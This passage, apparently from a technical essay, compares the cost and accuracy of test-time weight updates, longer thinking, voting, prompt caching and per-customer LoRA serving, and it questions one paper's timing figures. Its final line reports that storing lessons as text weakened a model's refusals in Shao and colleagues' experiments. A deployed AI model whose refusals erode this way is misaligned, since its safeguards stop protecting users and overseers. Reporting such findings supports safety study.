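For the four-billion-weight model, the paper's headline gains are 12.6 and 14.1 points over plain answers, and 6.1 and 8.6 points over thinking with the same compute. A vote over eight shorter attempts, also with the same compute, scored 36.6 and 28.2, better than one long attempt but worse than the weight updates.

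Thinking worked better than weight updates on short texts. In artificial bank records of 512 tokens, the same model found the faulty transaction 36 per cent of the time with thinking and 28 per cent with weight updates. At 9,560 tokens, it succeeded 1 per cent of the time with thinking and 8.4 per cent with weight updates. Weight updates also helped less with summaries, which depend less on finding one passage.

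The method has stronger support from experiments than from theory. Bansal and colleagues prove that an update increases the relevant token's lead if the training targets that token, but in practice the training uses random stretches of text. Their measurements are still consistent with the predicted effect. In the longest bank records, the relevant entries received 25 per cent of the attention after the updates, compared with 4 per cent with thinking.

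They also report that both methods take about the same time, which is harder to believe. Their timings match the 32 updates with 77 to 1,434 thinking tokens instead of 8,192. The standard deviation is also 4 per cent of the mean in every row, which would be very unlikely in real timings.

In a model with 32 layers of this size, the updated matrices hold over 500 million numbers, or about a gigabyte for each text in use. An operator could reuse the same updated matrices for several questions about a document, since the training uses only the document. Updates may also let a model need less context. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model that updated itself every 128 tokens did as well with a context of 512 tokens as a frozen model with 2,048.

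### Waiting time

The method that needs the least computation can be slow if it relies on one long attempt, because only separate attempts can run in parallel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested a reasoning model with 32 billion weights on 500 MATH problems. Longer reasoning used fewer tokens, but voting across separate attempts reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) also criticises the field for mostly minimising computation and ignoring how the whole serving system performs.

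Developers charge more for faster processing. At OpenAI's standard price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, the four extra attempts in the break-even example would cost 80 cents per answer, or $20,000 over 25,000 answers. According to Creole Studios, a software company, OpenAI charges half the standard rate for slower processing and twice the standard rate for its Fast mode, so the same attempts would cost 40 cents and $1.60 per answer, respectively.

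Extra computation may delay an answer by several minutes, as *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) points out. If the system already has the document, the model can do some of this work in advance by preparing notes on likely questions. This wastes computation if nobody asks them.

### Long prompts and caching

Lessons stored as text need no training, but the model has to process them with every request. Providers reduce this cost by caching the beginning of a prompt. They keep its keys and values and reuse them when a later request starts with exactly the same text. OpenAI's list prices in autumn 2026, per million tokens, were:

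| Model | Input | Cached input | Writing to the cache | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $12.50 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.50 |

Including 10,000 tokens of lessons in the prompt costs 10 cents per request on Astra, or 1 cent with caching. Over 25,000 requests, that comes to $2,500 without caching or about $250 plus the cache writes with it, far less than the $20,000 for extra attempts. OpenAI doubles Astra's input and cache rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

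Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. Reading it back costs between 2.5 and 10 per cent of the input price, depending on the model. Five-minute storage therefore saves money after one reuse and one-hour storage after two.

*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports that caching lowered the bill by 41 to 80 per cent in 500 agent sessions with 10,000-token prompts. The saving disappears if the harness rewrites the start of the prompt. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), an agent whose harness rebuilt the prompt at each step never reused any cached text and cost $2.06, slightly more than the $2.03 without caching. When the harness only added text at the end, the cost fell to $0.37, but the agent succeeded 74 per cent of the time. An agent with regularly edited notes cost $0.55 to $0.66 and succeeded every time, though in a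 small test.

Training can shorten the prompt by moving lessons into the weights. But any cached keys and values were computed with the old weights, so each new checkpoint generally has to start with an empty cache.

### Separate weights for each customer

An operator who trains a LoRA file for each customer has to reach the break-even number separately for each one. In the example, an operator with a hundred customers would have to generate 25,000 answers for each to break even.

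Each customer's added weights also have to be stored. In *Scute* (2026), a rank-64 LoRA file takes 0.34 gigabytes, so 1,024 customers would need about 350 gigabytes, far more than one ordinary graphics processor can hold. One processor did hold all 1,024 customers' weights with other methods, which add only a few megabytes per customer. It also met its response-time target at 1.5 times the request rate possible with equivalent LoRA files.

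Separate LoRA files also make it harder to process requests together. The processor can read the original weights once for all customers, but it has to read and apply each LoRA file separately. *LoRazor* (2026) reports that the throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program, falls as more files are in use. With 128 files, a system that skipped some of the LoRA calculations handled 2.55 times as many requests as vLLM on a Llama model and 3.02 times as many on a Mistral model.

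Adapter files of different ranks also slow one another down. In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), distributing the files among processors by rank and demand cut the number of processors needed by up to half. Giving customers separate prompts avoids these problems, because every customer uses the same weights.

### Testing each update

Every new checkpoint needs testing, and the compute this takes should be included in C. If the operator of the eight-billion-weight model uses 1,000 test questions and generates eight 4,000-token answers to each, testing takes 5.1 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is 8 per cent of the compute used for training, and it raises the break-even point from 25,000 to 27,000 answers.

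Eight samples per problem may be too few to show which abilities the model has lost. Xu and colleagues drew 128 per problem in their study of self-training. With 128 samples, the tests would take 8.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than the training itself, and the break-even point would rise to 57,000. An operator who updates the model every week has to repeat the tests every week, and any staff who try the model by hand have to spend time on it again.

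Storing lessons as text can also weaken a model's refusals, as it did in Shao and colleagues' experiments.
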